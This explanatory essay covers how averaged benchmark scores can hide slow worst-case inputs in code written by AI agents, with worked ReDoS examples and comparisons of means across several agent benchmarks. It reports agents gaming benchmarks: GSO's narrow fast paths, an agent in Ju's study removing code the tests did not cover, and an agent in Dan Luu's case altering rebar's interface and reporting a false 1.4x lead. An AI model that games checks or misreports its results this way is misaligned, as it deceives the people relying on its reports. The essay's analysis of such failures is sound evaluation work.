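# Averaged benchmark scores and worst-case failures in code written by AI agents

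## How a program can be fast on most inputs and stall on one

Programmers compare the speed of two programs by timing both on the same fixed set of tests, called a benchmark suite. For each test, they divide the old program's running time by the new program's to get the speedup. A speedup of 2 means the new program takes half as long, and 0.5 means it takes twice as long. A suite may hold hundreds of tests, so a claim that one program is faster usually rests on the average speedup.

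Until recently only people rewrote programs to raise such an average, but agents now do it too. An agent is a language model that edits, runs and tests code by itself over many steps. With a speedup as its goal, it can keep changing a program until the average is high. But the average covers only the tests in the suite. A program can do well on all of them and still have a slow input, meaning one that takes far longer than others of the same ordinary size. In bad cases the program runs for hours, or longer than anyone will wait. The best-documented slow inputs involve regular expressions, the search patterns that most programming languages offer.

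### The loop that makes a program faster

In *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers*, Ju (2026) describes the procedure in a case study from particle physics. The agent picks an idea for speeding up the program, implements it, checks that the output is still correct and measures the running time. If the new variant is faster than the best one so far, the agent commits it and compares later variants against it. If the variant is correct but no faster, the agent may adjust some settings and measure again. Once no setting seems worth tuning, the agent drops the idea and tries the next. Ju cites a similar procedure in autoresearch, a code repository by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. There an agent changes the training code of a language model, runs an experiment of fixed length, keeps or discards the change, and repeats the process overnight without supervision.

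Agents tend to stop at the first version that passes the tests. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes a controller that prevents this. When the agent signals that it has finished, the controller applies its patch, builds the program, runs the tests, measures where the program spends its time, and returns the results with a request to continue. Such loops are already common, and *PerfAgent* claims novelty only for the feedback and objective that drive its loop, both of which are specific to optimisation.

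*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 agents eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific programs. During that time an agent could run a public test as often as it liked, typically on two inputs. A separate verifier then timed the final program, typically on four inputs, including some the agent had not seen. Of the 512 outcomes, 472 passed the correctness checks, and the strongest agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, made 23 of the 32 programs at least twice as fast. Benchmarks of this kind score a program's speed only if the program is correct. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also divides the baseline's running time by that of the submitted program, and reports the result only after hidden correctness tests.

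### Average case and worst case

A handful of inputs can represent a program's speed only if its other inputs behave in much the same way. Computer scientists have two standard descriptions of how running time grows with input size. Write T(x) for the running time on input x, and p(x) for the share of inputs of size n that are x. Then:

- worst-case time W(n) = the largest T(x) among all inputs x of size n
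- average-case time A(n) = the sum of p(x) · T(x) over all inputs x of size n

Worst-case and average-case complexity describe how W(n) and A(n) grow as n grows. If the growth is linear, doubling the input size doubles the time, and if it is quadratic, the time quadruples. If the growth is exponential, adding a fixed amount to the input, perhaps one character, doubles the time.

The average running time depends on p, the weight given to each input. Whoever assembles a benchmark suite chooses p, knowingly or not, and gives every input outside the suite a weight of zero. The worst-case running time W(n) does not depend on p, so the choice of tests doesn't change it. The average and the worst case can also be very far apart, as one short pattern shows.

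### Two ways to match a pattern

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of strings. Most characters stand for themselves, but a few have special meanings: `+` after an item means one or more of it, `*` means zero or more, `?` means zero or one, and `|` separates alternatives. Parentheses group items, `^` marks the start of the text, and `$` marks its end. *On the Impact and Defeat of Regular Expression Denial of Service* (Davis, 2020) gives `.+@.+\..+` as a rough pattern for email addresses. It matches some characters, an @ sign, and more characters with a full stop among them. Web forms check what people type against patterns like this.

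A regex engine does the checking. In the standard account, it turns the pattern into an automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows that are each labeled with a character. The engine begins in a start state, reads the text from left to right and follows the arrows that fit each character. The text matches if some route ends in an accepting state. Often the next character fits two arrows, and the text read so far does not determine which one leads to a match. *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast* (Cox, 2007) illustrates this with the pattern `abab|abbb` and the text `abbb`.

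A backtracking engine tries one alternative at a time. To match the text `abbb` against the pattern `abab|abbb`, it tries `abab` first, fails at the third letter, then goes back to the start and tries `abbb`, which succeeds. The other method, which Ken Thompson published in 1968, follows both alternatives together. After the letters a and b, the automaton is in two states, and the third letter rules one of them out, so the engine reads the text only once.

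Backtracking is simple to program and usually fast. Davis notes that its running time is linear in the length of the text when no guess goes wrong. It also easily supports extensions such as backreferences, which require a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part exactly. Cox found backtracking in Perl, Python, Ruby, PHP and Java, and thirteen years later Davis still found it in many mainstream languages.

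### The textbook case: `^(a+)+$`

*Regular expression Denial of Service*, from the software security foundation OWASP, and Microsoft's *Backtracking in regular expressions* both use the pattern `^(a+)+$` to explain the problem. It matches any text made up of one or more letters a and nothing else. The inner `a+` matches a run of a's, and the outer `+` allows one or more runs in a row. The simpler pattern `^a+$` matches exactly the same texts, so both give the same results on any correctness test. The nesting only adds ways to reach the same answer. For example, aaa can be matched as one run of three or as a run of two followed by a run of one.

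On a text of a's alone this does no harm. The engine takes all the letters as one run, finds the end of the text and stops. Put an X at the end and no match exists, but a backtracking engine can report this only after it has tried every possibility. For aaaX it goes through them in this order, and each time it needs the end of the text and finds another character:

| Attempt | Runs of a's taken | Next character |
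|---|---|---|
| 1 | aaa | X |
| 2 | aa, a | X |
| 3 | aa | a |
| 4 | a, aa | X |
| 5 | a, a, a | X |
| 6 | a, a | a |
| 7 | a | a |

The engine has tried every way of splitting every prefix (every stretch of a's that begins at the start of the text). A prefix of k letters has k − 1 gaps between letters, and each gap either is or is not a boundary between runs, so there are 2^(k−1) ways to split it. For n letters the total is

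1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1.

For n = 3 that gives the seven attempts in the table, and each further letter doubles the number and adds one. OWASP counts 16 paths for four a's and 65,536 for sixteen, which is 2^n; the difference of one is a matter of what counts as a path. At an assumed 100 million attempts a second, the times are:

| Letters a before the X | Attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|
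| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0.01 seconds |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 11 seconds |
| 40 | 1,099,511,627,775 | 3 hours |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | 130 days |

In a measurement on Microsoft's page, a text of 27 a's matched in 0.002 seconds, while a text of the same length ending in an exclamation mark took 5.2 seconds to fail, nearly three thousand times as long. The formula gives about 67 million attempts for the failed match, or 13 million a second. At that rate, 40 letters would take about a day. An attacker who can send such a text to a web service can keep its processors busy with very little effort. This attack is called regular expression denial of service, or ReDoS.

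Suppose the same pattern is run on random strings of 41 lower-case letters. Twenty-five out of 26 do not begin with an a, and the engine rejects them before it completes a single attempt. Most of the rest have one a at the front and take one attempt. Longer runs of a's take more attempts, but their frequency falls much faster than the number of attempts grows, so the average is about 1/24 of an attempt per text. The worst text of that length, 40 a's followed by some other letter, takes 1.1 trillion attempts, but a tester who drew random texts would find that the pattern runs very quickly.

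Slow inputs are usually texts that fail to match, but a successful match can be slow too. Cox wrote a pattern with n copies of `a?` followed by n copies of `a`, and matched it against a string of n a's. Each `a?` can match one letter or nothing, and a backtracking engine tries the letter first. The match succeeds only if every `a?` matches nothing, which is the last of the 2^n combinations the engine tries. With n = 29, Perl took over sixty seconds, while Cox's implementation of Thompson's method, in under 400 lines of C, took twenty microseconds.

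### Why an automaton does not stall

An engine that tracks all the automaton's states at once saves time because it records which states it could be in, not how it reached them. Under the pattern `^(a+)+$`, each a after the first could continue the current run or begin a new one, and a backtracking engine tries these possibilities separately. In the automaton, both lead to the same state, from which the engine can read another a or, if the text ends there, accept. The state-tracking engine lists that state only once, so its list is as short after forty a's as after one. When the engine then reads the X, no transition matches, so the list becomes empty and the engine reports no match.

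Cox notes that an automaton with s states can be in at most s of them at once, though up to 2^s paths may lead through it. Thompson's method tracks only the states. His construction produces at most one state per character of the pattern, and no state has more than two arrows leaving it. Each character of text therefore takes a number of steps at most proportional to the pattern's length m, and a text of n characters takes at most a number proportional to m × n. For the seven-character pattern and a text of 41 characters, m × n is 287, compared with a trillion attempts. Davis gives a looser bound, proportional to the square of the number of states, because he allows for automata in which every state has arrows to every other, but his bound is also linear in the length of the text.

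Davis also explains that backtracking engines have trouble with ambiguous patterns, in which the same text can take more than one route through the automaton. If a state has two different routes back to itself on the same piece of text, as in `^(a+)+$`, every repetition of that piece doubles the number of routes, and the time is exponential. The pattern `a*a*` has two loops in a row that accept the same letters, so the routes differ only in where they pass from the first loop to the second. The number of possible crossing points grows in proportion to the length of the text, and each can require a pass over the text, so the total time is quadratic.

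### A quadratic search with a harmless pattern

A search can take quadratic time even when the pattern is unambiguous. Tim Peters, in the Python forum thread *Claude Code*, gave the example `\d+\s+`, which matches one or more digits followed by one or more whitespace characters. No character is both a digit and whitespace, so no text can match in two ways. If the match has to begin at the start of the text, it fails almost at once on a long run of digits with no space after it.

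Searching is different, because a match may begin anywhere. The engine starts at the first digit, reads all n digits, finds no whitespace and gives up on that starting point. It then starts at the second digit and reads n − 1, then at the third, and so on down to the last. The number of digits it reads is

n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2.

Before it gives up on a starting point, the engine also drops the matched digits one at a time and checks for whitespace after each shorter run, which roughly doubles the work. Peters tried a variant of the pattern that prevents this backtracking. It halved the time, but the time still grew quadratically.

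At 100 million digits a second, the quadratic search takes half a second on a run of 10,000 digits and 50 seconds on a run of 100,000. The run would need about 1.5 million digits to take three hours, the time the exponential case takes with 40 a's and an X. In Peters's experience, the quadratic slowdown becomes noticeable when his test string of three digits repeats thousands of times, and the exponential slowdown after a few dozen repetitions. Tests with short texts can therefore miss a quadratic slowdown that appears later, when somebody gives the program a large file.

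Repairing the pattern by hand is also easy to get wrong. Peters asked ChatGPT for a version that always runs in linear time, and it first suggested putting `^` at the front. That removes the restarts but also changes what the pattern finds. In the text "5-345 ", the match begins at the third character, so the altered pattern would miss it. ChatGPT later found a correct fix that adds only two characters. An engine that tracks all states needs no such fix for a single search, because it can add the start state to its list at every character and so consider every starting point in one pass.

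### What the loop cannot measure

Cox says that cases as dramatic as his examples are rare in practice, but milder ones occur, for instance when a programmer uses five copies of `(.*)` to split a line into five fields. He thinks an engine with predictable speed on all inputs is clearly a better choice than one that is usually quick but may need years on some.

An agent in an optimisation loop may have only the timings to judge a change by. Suppose it replaces a state-tracking engine with a backtracking one that takes half the time on every text in the suite. The speedup is 2 on each test, and therefore on any average of them, so the loop keeps the change. If the suite contains no text like a row of a's with an X at the end, the three-hour run never happens, and the measurements are the same as if the new engine were twice as fast on everything.

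Worse, protection against rare inputs often slows a program slightly on common ones, so a loop that rewards speed on the common ones will tend to remove it. Ju's study contains a small example, though the failure there is a wrong answer, not the long wait of the regex examples. The program finds each point's neighbours within a fixed radius and keeps the K nearest. In one run, for K of 256 and above, the agent removed the code that selects the nearest K when there are more than K candidates. The correctness tests covered K only up to 64, so they did not check this change. On the physics data every point had fewer than K neighbours, so the output was exact, but on denser data it could be wrong. This version took 250.2 milliseconds, about one per cent less than the 253.0 milliseconds of the best earlier variant among the run's main experiments.

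Some scoring rules do not penalize a slowdown even when it is measured. Liu and colleagues score a program by the share of running time it saves, with a floor of zero. A correct program that runs ten times slower than the original therefore scores zero, the same as one the agent left unchanged.

In *The benchmarkpocalypse* (2026), the software engineer Dan Luu describes having an agent spend a month building a regex engine against a fairly comprehensive benchmark suite. The agent reported a winning score, which Luu later had to correct. When he ran the engine on tests from outside the suite, some took so long that he did not wait for them to finish.

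## What an average does to one very slow result

Several methods reduce a list of speedups to one number. They give nearly the same answer when the results are alike. When one result is far worse than the rest, some of these numbers hardly change and others fall almost to zero, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

### The formulas

Suppose a suite has n tests, and sᵢ is the speedup on test i. Benchmarks use three kinds of mean:

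- arithmetic mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n
- geometric mean = (s₁ · s₂ · … · sₙ)^(1/n)
- harmonic mean = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

The arithmetic mean is the everyday average. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the speedups and converts the result back, so a test that runs twice as fast cancels one that runs half as fast. The harmonic mean averages the values of 1/sᵢ, each of which is a test's new running time as a fraction of the old, and takes the reciprocal to get a speedup. The harmonic mean is never larger than the geometric mean, which is never larger than the arithmetic mean. All three are equal only when every test has the same speedup.

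Other summaries use the running times sorted from shortest to longest. The median is the middle time, or the point halfway between the middle two if n is even. The p-th percentile is the time at position p · n/100 (rounded up), and the maximum is the last time in the list. High percentiles and the maximum are tail statistics, which describe only the worst results.

### One slow test in a hundred

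Suppose a suite has 100 tests, each of which took the old program one second. The new program runs 99 of them 1.5 times as fast, in two thirds of a second each, but takes a million times as long on the last one. That is eleven and a half days, so most benchmarks would stop the test before it finished. The table covers three cases: the benchmark lets the test finish, stops it after 300 seconds and records 300 seconds as the time, or stops it and leaves it out.

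| Summary | Full result | Entered as 300 seconds | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean speedup | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Median speedup | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Geometric mean speedup | 1.30 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| Harmonic mean speedup | 0.0001 | 0.27 | 1.50 |
| 99th percentile of running time | 0.67 s | 0.67 s | 0.67 s |
| Longest running time | 1,000,000 s | 300 s | 0.67 s |

The median depends only on the middle of the list. Forty-nine of the 100 tests could be a million times slower and the median would still be 1.5. One slow test can lower the arithmetic mean by at most 0.015, its own contribution, because a speedup cannot fall below zero.

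The geometric mean reacts weakly, falling by 2.3 per cent each time the slow test takes ten times longer. It would drop to 1, where the new program counts as no faster than the old, only if the slow test ran for about 8.6 billion years. The harmonic mean drops to 1 when that test takes 34 seconds, because the new program then needs 100 seconds for the whole suite, the same as the old one.

The 99th percentile misses the slow test altogether. With 100 results it is the second-longest time, and only the longest is bad.

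Even the harmonic mean can hide a slowdown if the other tests improve enough. Liu and colleagues give the example of two tests with speedups of 0.75 and 1,000. The first test takes a third longer than before, but the second takes almost no time, so the harmonic mean is about 2 / (1/0.75), or 1.5. In a suite of 100 tests, if 99 became almost instantaneous, the remaining test could take almost 100 times as long as before without bringing the harmonic mean below 1.

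### Tests that never finish

In the last column of the table, every summary describes a program that is 1.5 times as fast as the old one and has no slow input. A test that reaches its time limit has no running time, so a script that averages the recorded times will skip it unless the script's author chose a value to enter. Dan Luu gave up waiting for some of his regex tests, so he also had no running times for them to average.

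When a test times out, recording the time limit as its result is better than leaving the test out, but then the limit affects the score. In the example, the harmonic mean is 0.27 with a limit of 300 seconds, so the new program counts as much slower than the old one, but with a limit of ten seconds the mean is 1.32 and the program counts as faster. Medians and percentiles are less affected because they need only the rank of a result, and a test that timed out belongs at the slow end whatever its true time would have been. The maximum can be reported only as a lower bound, such as "more than 300 seconds".

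Accelerate Bench, a benchmark of 32 scientific programs by Liu and colleagues, treats a timeout as a failure of the program. If an agent's program times out, runs out of memory or gives wrong output, it receives a reward of zero, which counts in the average. Only runs that broke down for outside reasons, such as a lost cloud job, are left unscored and replaced.

### The dispute over means

People who compare computers have argued about these means since the 1980s. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, objected to the arithmetic mean of normalized results, meaning running times divided by those of a reference machine. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, illustrates the problem by comparing two computers, A and B. One program takes ten times as long on B as on A, and another takes a tenth as long. With A as the reference, B's relative times are 10 and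 0.1, which average 5.05, so A appears about five times faster. If B is the reference instead, A's relative times are 0.1 and 10, which again average 5.05, so B appears about five times faster.

The geometric mean of 10 and 0.1 is 1, whichever computer is the reference. Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean because the choice of reference does not change how the machines rank. With the harmonic mean, the ranking can change. In the same example, the harmonic mean is about 0.2 whichever computer is the reference, which would make each computer five times slower than the other. The problem is smaller when an agent rewrites a program, since the original program is the natural reference.

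Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, instead required a good summary to agree with total time, because he considered the time needed for a given amount of computing the ultimate measure. His example has two programs of 100 million operations each, run on three hypothetical computers. The means in the table are in millions of operations per second.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
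|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Program 2 | 1,000 s | 100 s | 20 s |
| Total time | 1,001 s | 110 s | 40 s |
| Arithmetic mean rate | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean rate | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean rate | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 1 needs 25 times as long as computer 3 for the two programs, yet its arithmetic mean rate is ten times higher. By the geometric mean, computers 1 and 2 are equal, although one takes nine times as long as the other. Only the harmonic mean agrees with the total times, and the algebra shows why. If each program performs F operations and program i takes Tᵢ seconds, its rate is F/Tᵢ, and the harmonic mean of the rates is

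n / (T₁/F + … + Tₙ/F) = nF / (T₁ + … + Tₙ),

which is the total number of operations divided by the total time.

Smith granted that the geometric mean gives the same ranking whatever the reference machine, but called it "consistently wrong". His evidence was an example from Fleming and Wallace's own article, with three processors and two programs that make up 60 and 40 per cent of the workload. Processor Y takes 10 seconds on the first program and 80 on the second, X takes 20 and 40, and Z takes 40 and 20. The weighted average times are 38 seconds for Y, 28 for X and 32 for Z, so Y is the slowest. The weighted geometric means are 23.0, 26.4 and 30.3, which makes Y the fastest.

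Smith's argument carries over to speedups only with the right weights. Liu and colleagues write Bⱼ for the old program's time on test j and Tⱼ for the new program's, and show that

(sum of Bⱼ) / (sum of Tⱼ) = 1 / (sum of wⱼ/sⱼ), where wⱼ = Bⱼ / (sum of all B).

The ratio of total times is therefore a harmonic mean in which each test counts in proportion to its old running time, so it can hide a slowdown on a very short test. Suppose 99 tests took a second each and the last took a microsecond, and the new program runs them with the same speedups as before. The total falls from 99 seconds to 67, a speedup of 1.48, even though the last test now takes a second instead of a microsecond. The harmonic mean with equal weights is still 0.0001. A single regex match is usually short, so a benchmark that adds up times could hide a very large slowdown in one.

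The choice of mean remained unsettled after Smith's paper. In 1995 a project group at SPEC, an industry body that publishes benchmarks, chose a weighted geometric mean as the composite score for its graphics tests, as Licea-Kane reports in *Weighted Geometric Mean Selected for SPECviewperf Composite Numbers*. Fourteen years after Smith's paper, John found in *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance* that researchers still seemed unclear about which mean to use for which measure.

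Mashey (2005), in *Summarizing performance is no mean feat*, argued that the two sides were answering different questions. Someone who knows the workload wants to know how long it will take, which total time measures. Someone who has only a sample of programs wants to estimate how two machines compare on programs in general, which is a statistical question. Ratios are often distributed symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, and the geometric mean is then a sensible estimate of the middle. Mashey also wanted a standard deviation and a confidence interval reported with it. In the example of 100 tests, the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of 4.1. Without the slow test it would be exactly 1, so a reader who saw both the mean and the standard deviation would know that something was wrong.

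### Why services watch percentiles

*The Tail at Scale* (2013), by Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso, both then at Google, gives companies that run large online services a practical reason to look past the average. In its example, a server usually answers in ten milliseconds, but one answer in 100 takes a second or more. If the slow answers take exactly one second, the average is about 20 milliseconds, which sounds fine.

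Suppose that a server takes at least a second to answer 1 per cent of the time, and that a request needs answers from 100 such servers and must wait for all of them. The chance that all 100 are fast is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, so 63 per cent of users wait at least a second. An operator who tracks each server's 99th percentile sees the one-second answers directly.

A percentile still leaves out how slow the results above its cut-off are. An input that occurs once in a million requests leaves the 99th and 99.9th percentiles unchanged, even if it occupies a processor for a day.

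### GSO: matching a human expert

Designers of benchmarks for agents that optimise code have had to take a side in the dispute over means. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 tasks from the histories of ten open-source codebases, including the numerical library NumPy and the data analysis library pandas. Each task is based on a change in which a developer made the code much faster. The agent gets the code from before that change and one performance test, and tries to match the developer's speedup. The benchmark then runs further performance tests that the agent has not seen.

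For each task, GSO computes the harmonic mean of the speedups relative to the developer's version:

S = n / (sum of T(agent, i) / T(developer, i)).

The agent succeeds on a task if its program is correct and S is at least 0.95, and its score is the share of tasks on which it succeeds. If a task has ten tests and the agent's code runs as fast as the developer's on nine of them, it can take at most about 1.5 times as long on the tenth and still succeed. A program that narrowly misses the threshold counts as one failure, just like one that never finishes, so the final score does not show how badly the agent failed a task.

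Shetty and colleagues rejected the geometric mean because of a case with two tests, one with a speedup of 0.1 and the other of 1,000. The geometric mean is 10, although the first test now takes ten times as long as before. The harmonic mean is 0.2. They write that agents do make such changes and can "game" the geometric mean this way. Their examples are narrow fast paths: one agent sped up a NumPy function only for arrays of matching shapes, and another added a shortcut to a date-formatting function that applies only to the default monthly format. These changes produce a large gain on some inputs and nothing on the rest. The examples support only half of the argument because none includes a test that became ten times slower.

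Shetty and colleagues also considered a geometric mean with a penalty for uneven results. If μ is the mean of the logarithms of the speedups and σ² their variance, the penalized score is exp(μ − γσ²/2), where γ sets the size of the penalty. With γ = 1, the suite with one test a million times slower scores 0.48 instead of 1.30, which correctly counts as worse than the original program. But if that test is a million times faster instead, the score is 0.70, which also counts as worse. They did not want a large gain on a minor test to lower the score. They chose the harmonic mean because slowdowns lower it sharply and extreme gains raise it only a little.

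### SWE-fficiency: a harmonic mean with a floor

Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-FFICIENCY*, also compare agents with human experts, on 498 tasks from nine Python libraries. For each task, they divide the agent's speedup by the expert's. If the expert made the code five times faster and the agent made it 1.2 times faster, the agent gets 0.24. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratios across all tasks. They cite Smith and a 2024 article by Eeckhout, *R.I.P. Geomean Speedup*, in support of this choice.

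A pure harmonic mean over 498 tasks could depend almost entirely on one of them, so Ma and colleagues replace any value below 0.001 with 0.001. Suppose an agent matches the expert on 497 tasks and, on the last one, submits a correct program that is a million times slower than the expert's. The agent would score about 0.0005 without the floor and 0.33 with it. The slow program still lowers the score noticeably, but it counts the same as one that is a few thousand times slower.

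An incorrect program lowers the total far less than a correct but extremely slow one. If a patch fails the tests, the benchmark uses the value the unchanged code would have earned, again with the floor of 0.001. If the expert's speedup on the last task was 5, a wrong patch there counts as 0.2 and the agent's total is 0.99.

An agent can get a low score on this scale without slowing anything down. The largest expert speedup in the collection is 249,000, and an agent that leaves that code unchanged also gets 0.001. To help separate these cases, Ma and colleagues report the share of patches that fail the tests, run slower than the original code, run faster than it, and beat the expert. Among the older models they tested, 1 to 18 per cent of patches were correct but slower than the original. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52 per cent of tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus on 43 per cent, but Claude 4.5 Opus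 had the higher harmonic mean, 0.225 against 0.148.

### Accelerate Bench: slowdowns entered as no change

Accelerate Bench has two main summaries, and both count a slower program as if its running time had not changed. The average share of running time saved has a floor of zero, and for the geometric mean Liu and colleagues enter every slower or incorrect program as a speedup of 1. A slight slowdown and an enormous one therefore count the same. If the 100-test example followed these rules, the geometric mean would be 1.49 and the average saving 33.0 per cent, compared with 1.50 and 33.3 per cent if the slow test had gone as well as the others.

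Liu and colleagues point out that the average saving is closely related to a harmonic mean. If r is the average saving, the harmonic mean of the adjusted speedups is 1/(1 − r), so the two always rank agents in the same order. The floor removes the harmonic mean's main strength, its sensitivity to slow results, while very large gains still have little effect on it.

A different agent comes first in each of the two summaries. The table shows the top three agents by average saving, plus Kimi K3, which came seventh.

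| Model | Average time saved | Geometric mean speedup | Tasks at least 1.25 times faster | Tasks at least 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.83 | 32 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 3.94 | 27 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 2.42 | 25 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 2.47 | 22 | 4 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads on time saved, Claude Opus 5.5 leads on the geometric mean, and Kimi K3 moves from seventh place to third. The rankings differ because the two measures give different weight to very large speedups. Making a program twice as fast saves 50 per cent of its time. Going from 10 times to 100 times as fast saves only another nine per cent of the original time, but it counts more than three times as much as the doubling in the geometric mean. An agent with a few enormous gains therefore does better on the geometric mean, while an agent with solid gains everywhere does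 better on time saved.

Part of the gap between the two leaders comes from stopped runs rather than speed, because the provider's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's runs and these count as failures. On the other 29 tasks, Opus saved 65.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for Sonnet's lead over all 32 tasks runs from 0.0 to 17.3 percentage points, so the two models are barely distinguishable with one run per task.

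### The case for averages

An average is much steadier than the results it summarizes. In an earlier version of Accelerate Bench, eight agents ran three times on every task. Liu and colleagues found that an agent's reward on a single task varied from run to run by 7 to 13 percentage points on average, while its average reward over all 32 tasks varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points. A maximum lacks this steadiness because one disturbance on the test machine can set it. It also tends to grow with the number of tests, so maxima from suites of different sizes are hard to compare.

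A single number also lets people rank many programs. Smith accepted that performance has many dimensions, but he expected people to use single numbers anyway and thought they should at least use a good one.

Maintainers sometimes accept a slowdown in one case to speed up another. Ma and colleagues describe a NumPy change that made operations on small arrays faster but added some overhead for large ones. The maintainers accepted it because small arrays were a common bottleneck. In pandas, maintainers accepted extra computation on short tables to fix a slowdown on long ones. A rule against slowing any case would have blocked both changes.

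How often does a faster total contain a slower case? Liu and colleagues checked 421 correct programs for which they had the times of every case:

| Overall speedup | Programs | With a slower case | With a case more than 5% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 342 | 102 | 28 |
| At least 1.25 | 175 | 8 | 5 |
| At least 2 | 107 | 0 | 0 |

Slower cases were common among programs with small gains, though some were probably measurement noise. Of the eight programs in the second row, only one was slower than the original in every repeated timing of the case in question. Programs with large gains had no slower cases. This is good evidence that the averages were not masking slow results among the inputs the benchmark ran, but it ran only four or five per program. Liu and colleagues add that no choice of mean guarantees that every case improves. A benchmark that requires every case to improve has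 to test each one separately and allow a margin for noise.

The means, the median, the percentiles and the maximum are all calculated from measured results, so they leave out any input that nobody ran. If one input in 10,000 is slow, a suite of 100 inputs drawn at random has a 99 per cent chance (0.9999^100) of containing no slow ones.

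## An agent-built regex engine that won its benchmark

In 2026 Dan Luu let an agent spend a month raising an average benchmark score of this kind. He wanted to see what a current agent would do with a hard optimisation problem and almost no supervision. The agent built a regex engine called FRE, and *The benchmarkpocalypse*, which Luu published that August, describes what happened when he checked the score. At least once a week, he had noticed somebody claiming a large speedup that held on a benchmark but not in real use. Such claims were made before agents existed. Sun, a workstation maker, once found a way to run one program in the SPECfp2000 suite 12 times faster, and skilled engineers of that time put a lot of work into similar tricks.

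### The suite and the engine to beat

The agent tested its engine on rebar, a benchmark suite by Andrew Gallant, who publishes as BurntSushi. Each benchmark has a pattern, a text to search and a task. Rebar's *Benchmark Definition* explains that the task may be to compile the pattern, count its matches in one long text, or search a text line by line and count the lines that match. The engine returns a number, usually a count, and rebar discards the measurement if the number is wrong.

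Gallant explained how rebar ranks engines in a Hacker News discussion, copied on the site hckrnws. On each benchmark, rebar divides an engine's median time by that of the fastest engine. If one engine takes 35 nanoseconds and the fastest takes 25, their ratios are 1.4 and 1.0. An engine's overall figure is the geometric mean of its ratios on the benchmarks it took part in. An engine drops out of a benchmark if it lacks a required feature, rejects the pattern as too big or runs out of time, so its overall figure leaves out its timeouts. On one particularly hard benchmark, most engines run out of time.

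Gallant does not offer this figure as an overall ranking. In his description of rebar, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, he calls it "a biased barometer" of how fast some engines are on hand-picked tasks. Luu also doubts that every benchmark deserves equal weight. He writes that a useful summary would have to reflect how people use regexes, and that it might take two numbers or a hundred.

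The benchmark compared FRE with the regex crate, the standard regex library for the programming language Rust. Gallant also wrote the crate, and he explains in *Regex engine internals as a library* that he modeled it on RE2, a linear-time engine by Russ Cox. The crate combines several methods. If every match has to begin with one of a few fixed words, it first looks for those words, which processors can do very quickly, and runs the full matcher only where it finds one. For other patterns it often uses an automaton that it builds while it searches. This is fast but finds only where a match begins and ends, so a slower method has to locate the text matched by the parts of the pattern in parentheses. On small inputs the crate may backtrack, but it records what it has tried and never repeats it.

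These methods took years to develop. When Gallant ran old and new versions of the crate on the same 34 rebar benchmarks, the 2023 release was about four times as fast as version 1.0 from 2018. The average speed of an engine with many special methods also depends heavily on which patterns the suite includes, because a developer can add a fast method for each kind it includes and leave everything else to a slow general one.

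### A month in the loop

Luu told the agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, not to overfit to rebar, and then left it alone. The agent took a couple of weeks to match the Rust crate and another couple to report a geometric mean 1.4 times faster. Luu writes that, in the past, even a misleading claim of this size would have required a good knowledge of string matching, regex engines and low-level optimisation. FRE also has a mode that compiles a pattern to machine code, which would have required some knowledge of compilers as well.

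To find out whether the speed carried over, he needed tests the agent had not worked on. He did not trust a model to design them, and he knew too little about regex performance to judge the model's choices. The first few public benchmarks he looked at were already part of rebar. He settled on the benchmarks for ripgrep, a file-search program that Gallant also maintains. Rebar leaves them out because they are too large.

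On this holdout, FRE was 10 times slower than the Rust crate in the cases that finished. In others it took so long that Luu stopped waiting. He attributes the unfinished cases to an "algorithmic blow-up" without saying what kind. The cause could be exponential backtracking, a quadratic search through a very long text, or slow preparation of the pattern. Gallant notes that an engine that builds a complete automaton in advance, with exactly one possible state after each character, may need time exponential in the length of the pattern.

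Rebar includes a few hard cases. In one of its benchmarks, engines must find every match in a text, and even automaton-based engines take time proportional to m × n², where m is the length of the pattern and n is the length of the text. These tests did not prevent FRE from stalling on other hard cases.

### Telling the agent about the holdout

Luu then told the agent that he was judging its engine on a holdout set. After the agent worked on it further, FRE was 2.4 times slower than the Rust crate on the holdout overall. Luu found that some of the holdout tests measured things that made little sense to test, at least with the same weight as the others. On the tests that seemed to matter, FRE was 4 times slower. He does not say whether the tests that had stalled now finished, or how the overall figure treats them if they did not.

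Luu concludes that announcing a holdout worked better than telling the agent not to overfit or cheat, as it had when he tried it before. But he didn't run a second agent for as long without the announcement, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. In a follow-up post, *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, he writes that he also told the agent it was doing poorly on the holdout, so it knew more than that a holdout existed. He has tried too few examples to know whether this approach works in general.

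### The score on rebar was wrong too

Shortly before publishing, Luu spent a minute looking at the rebar results and found that the agent's reported 1.4-times lead over the Rust crate was wrong. He had told the agent to run the benchmarks the way rebar runs them, but it had changed the interface between rebar and the engine, which allowed FRE to make some extra optimisations. With the original interface restored, FRE was 1.5 times slower than the Rust crate, though still twice as fast as RE2. The changed interface had improved FRE's score by a factor of about 2.1 (1.4 × 1.5).

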